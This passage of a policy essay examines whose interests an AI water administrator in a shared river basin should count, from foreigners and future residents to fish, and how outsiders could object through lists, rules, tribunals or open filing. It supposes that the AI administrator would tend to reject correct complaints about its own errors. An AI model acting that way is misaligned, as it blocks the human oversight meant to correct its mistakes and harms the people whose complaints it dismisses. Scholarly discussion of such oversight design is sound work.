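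Another objection is that most voters would probably reject a system that gave animals an equal say, and trying to impose one might cause a backlash that leaves animals worse off. Supporters of the idea accept this, and think it could be a reason to choose the human version in practice.

The all-sentient version counts future beings only once they exist. Otherwise the AI could create huge numbers of easily pleased minds and then satisfy those. The precaution is sensible, but it means that people born in the basin a century from now would be counted only after the groundwater had gone. Until then they would depend on the goodwill of those already alive, as they would if the system started with humans alone.

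### What AI developers have decided so far

AI companies already decide how their models should treat people who do not use them. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published an 84-page statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). The statement, *Claude's Constitution*, is written mainly for Claude itself. It sets up a hierarchy with Anthropic at the top, then businesses that build products with Claude, then users (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*). The final authority is Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes".

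Anthropic wants Claude to consider people who cannot give it instructions. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing their interests. When a request might cause harm, Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the welfare of any nonhuman beings that matter morally. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the company as not wanting to overstate the likelihood that Claude itself is a moral patient or "dismiss it out of hand".

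OpenAI announced a reorganised version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fish and later residents cannot tell a model what they intend, so they would presumably have to rely on the value of minimising harm, or on users who care about them.

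Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for Claude (Cohen and Suzor, 2024, *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*). Anthropic decided whom to include when it chose whom to recruit, and people in other countries could not vote to change that decision.

Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution as its understanding improves. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi says he would like the company to promise always to consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, and the latest Claude Opus model before making changes, and to disclose publicly if it overrules either of them. This would be a modest check, but it would give no say to anyone outside the company whom Claude affects.

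These documents cover general-purpose models, and a government could give an AI administrator quite different instructions. But they show that even for a chatbot, someone has to decide whose interests count, and that the developer currently does.

### Why a careful count would still need objectors

An AI administrator that counts everyone may still misjudge how much they have at stake. If the 500,000 foreigners count at full weight, Policy A is better only if they lose less than 4 units each on average, because citizens gain 2 million units from it. Suppose the system estimates the value of water from what people pay for it. Downstream farmers take most of their water from the river for free, so the system estimates their average loss at 3 units when it is really 6. It then wrongly chooses Policy A, even though its objective is fair.

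Something similar happened in Australia, where the "robodebt" scheme claimed money back from people on welfare. It often averaged their annual income evenly across the year, so many people with irregular work received demands for debts they did not owe. According to Cohen and Suzor, exposing the scheme took complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission.

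A tribunal can also do much better when objectors choose which decisions it reviews. Suppose the system makes 100 decisions and one is wrong. People challenge only five, and the wrong one is among them because the person it harmed knows her own circumstances. A tribunal that is right 90% of the time will usually fix that mistake, and on average will wrongly overturn 0.4 of the other four decisions. The average number of mistakes falls from 1 to 0.5. This works only if the people harmed by wrong decisions can challenge them and most other people don't, so it matters a great deal who can object.

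A second reply to the opening argument is that a mistake in the starting list may never be corrected. Yudkowsky hoped that those on the list would notice who was missing. They may, but if they benefit from the omission, they have a reason not to. The concern raised on Arbital that designers might include too many beings is also fair, since those beings could then vote to stay. A right to object from outside the list helps with both problems. The farmer could argue that the system leaves her out, and an upstream citizen could argue that it gives the fish too much weight.

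The other reply is that counting someone's interests doesn't give her an explanation or a hearing. Even when Policy A is the right choice, the farmer has less water than before, and she may reasonably want someone to tell her why and to listen if she thinks the reason is bad. Cohen and Suzor add that the prospect of a challenge gives those in power an incentive to keep paying attention.

This reply works only for those who can understand an answer. Fish can't understand an explanation of a decision, and future residents will read it too late to influence the decision. The main reason to let proxies object on their behalf is therefore to prevent mistakes.

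### Changing who is there to count

People who dislike the result of a count can also try to change the values being counted. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that most writers on these systems treat society's values as fixed. In his starkest example, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country, which has spent its money on weapons instead, kills everyone in the first country, and the AI then follows the rival's values.

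Past violence affects who is alive to be counted. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples in the Americas would be far more numerous today without genocide, and that they tend to place more value on nature and on future generations. A system that counts only the living therefore gives those values less influence. Governments have also forcibly sterilised people to keep certain groups small.

In the basin, gentler methods would be enough. If every foreigner counts fully and loses 6 units under Policy A, Policy B scores higher as long as more than about 333,000 foreigners live downstream. If upstream officials made life so difficult there that 200,000 of the 500,000 moved away, Policy A would score 8.2 million and Policy B 8 million. The AI administrator might bring this about without anyone planning it. A few dry summers would drive farmers out, and each departure would reduce the losses it counts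 from the next dry summer.

Officials could also change what people want without changing the population. Poor people sometimes adapt to poverty by wanting less. If the farmers who stayed gave up on irrigation and said in a survey that they would now lose only 3 units under Policy A, the system would choose Policy A again.

Trying to stop all such influence would be a mistake, because teaching and honest argument also change people's values. If the farmer persuades upstream citizens to care about her, she too has changed the total. Baum concludes that designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and that they cannot get it from the count. For instance, a rule that includes all living adults does not itself condemn murder, since the victims are no longer living adults. The standard has to come from the law or some other ethical view.

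Baum notes that AI systems of this kind exist mainly for research, so there is time to design protections. One possibility is a hybrid that mainly maximises welfare and follows people's expressed values where doing so reduces welfare only slightly. But the example of the departing farmers shows that a welfare total can also be manipulated. The legislature could instead count everyone who lived in the basin when it approved the system, including those who leave later. It would then have to update the list for births and new arrivals. A displaced farmer could at least object that the government caused her absence, unless the rules on who may object also require her to live there.

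### Four ways to admit objectors

If the upstream country accepts that some outsiders should be able to challenge the AI administrator's objective, it could write a fixed list of who may object, give the AI a rule for admitting objectors, set up an independent body to decide, or let anyone object and quickly dismiss weak complaints.

| | Foreigners | Later residents | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Admitted if the list names them | Admitted through a named commissioner | Admitted through a named group |
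| Rule applied by the AI | Depends on its forecast of their losses | Depends on its discount rate | Depends on its estimate of what fish feel |
| Independent body | Can admit one claim for all of them | Chooses a proxy | Chooses between rival proxies |
| Open to all, with a merits filter | Any of them can file | Anyone can file for them | Anyone can file for them |

A fixed list is the quickest option because nobody has to argue about admission. It might name the downstream government, any registered downstream farmer, a commissioner for future residents and a conservation group for the fish. Overload is unlikely if the list is short. But lists go out of date. If the AI administrator starts to consider Policy C, that policy may harm a third country that the legislature overlooked when it wrote the list, and only the legislature can add it. Naming a single group for the fish also leaves them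 without help if that group loses interest or takes the government's money.

A rule that the AI applies would be almost as quick and could handle any number of applicants. Suppose the rule admits anyone who stands to lose at least 1 unit. If the system multiplies losses by welfare weights before applying the rule, nobody with a weight of zero can qualify, however much they lose. The legislature could require it to use unweighted losses. But if the system's map puts the farmer's well in the wrong valley, it will predict that she loses nothing and reject her application, which would stop her from reporting the map error.

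Later residents would have a similar problem. If each of them stands to lose 30 units in a century, the loss counts as about 1.6 units today at a discount rate of 3% and 0.6 at 4%. Their proxy could object at the first rate but not at the second, even if she wanted to object to the discount rate itself. For the fish, the system would need an estimate of how much they suffer, which is one of the main things their proxy would dispute. An AI administrator could reasonably help to identify and notify people its decisions might harm, but it should not have the power to refuse them.

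With an independent admissions body, the AI would not judge complaints against itself. The body could let one farmer represent all the foreigners in the same position, admit the third country when Policy C appears, and hear two groups that disagree about what is good for the fish. Its weakness is delay, which would make group claims essential. If staff could decide 50 applications a day, individual applications from all 500,000 foreigners would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 years.

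The body's members would also need protection from the government they might embarrass. Cohen and Suzor give discouraging examples from AI companies. Google disbanded an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, failed to consult its ethics board about plans for Taser-armed drones in schools, and many members resigned. Those boards were only advisory, so a body with legal powers might do better. Cohen and Suzor recommend secure tenure for such gatekeepers and rules against conflicts of interest. They also think objective criteria can keep out people acting in bad faith, and that officials should not fill places purely by invitation.

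Opening the process to everyone goes further. As with public-interest standing in the courts, the farmer, an upstream student or a biologist on another continent could object on behalf of the foreigners, the later residents or the fish. Nobody would have to foresee who might be affected. The drawback is the number of complaints. Suppose 10,000 arrive and 100 of them are good. A filter that passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the rest would send 90 good complaints and 495 weak ones to the tribunal. The tribunal could manage those 585, but ten good complaints would be lost unless the objectors could appeal.

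The design of the filter would then matter more than the rule on who may file. The filter should let through evidence that the objective itself leaves someone out, as well as evidence that the AI administrator failed to follow it. The AI administrator would tend to reject correct complaints about its own errors, so it should not sort the complaints, even though it has the most information about the river. A different AI model could group duplicates and check references, and people from outside the water agency could decide which complaints to dismiss.

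All of these arrangements, except perhaps the fixed list and the AI's rule, could take months to admit a claim, while the AI administrator keeps adjusting the sluices every hour. The delay is acceptable for most adjustments, because the government can compensate the farmer if she wins. But money would not refill an aquifer or bring back a species of fish, so the tribunal should be able to order a temporary limit on pumping, or a minimum flow, when a complaint shows a real risk of permanent harm. To discourage people from filing complaints just to cause delays, the order could lapse after 60 days unless the tribunal finds a serious case to answer.

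These methods can also be combined. A short list could give the downstream government and the official proxies immediate access, while everyone else goes through an open process with an independent filter. That seems better than any one method, because those most likely to have a good case would not have to wait, and those the legislature forgot could still seek access.

Someone would still have to appoint the people who run the filter. A treaty could let the downstream government choose half of them, much as the Māori tribes nominate one of the Whanganui River's two guardians. The later residents and the fish cannot nominate anyone, so their protection would depend on whom the two governments chose.
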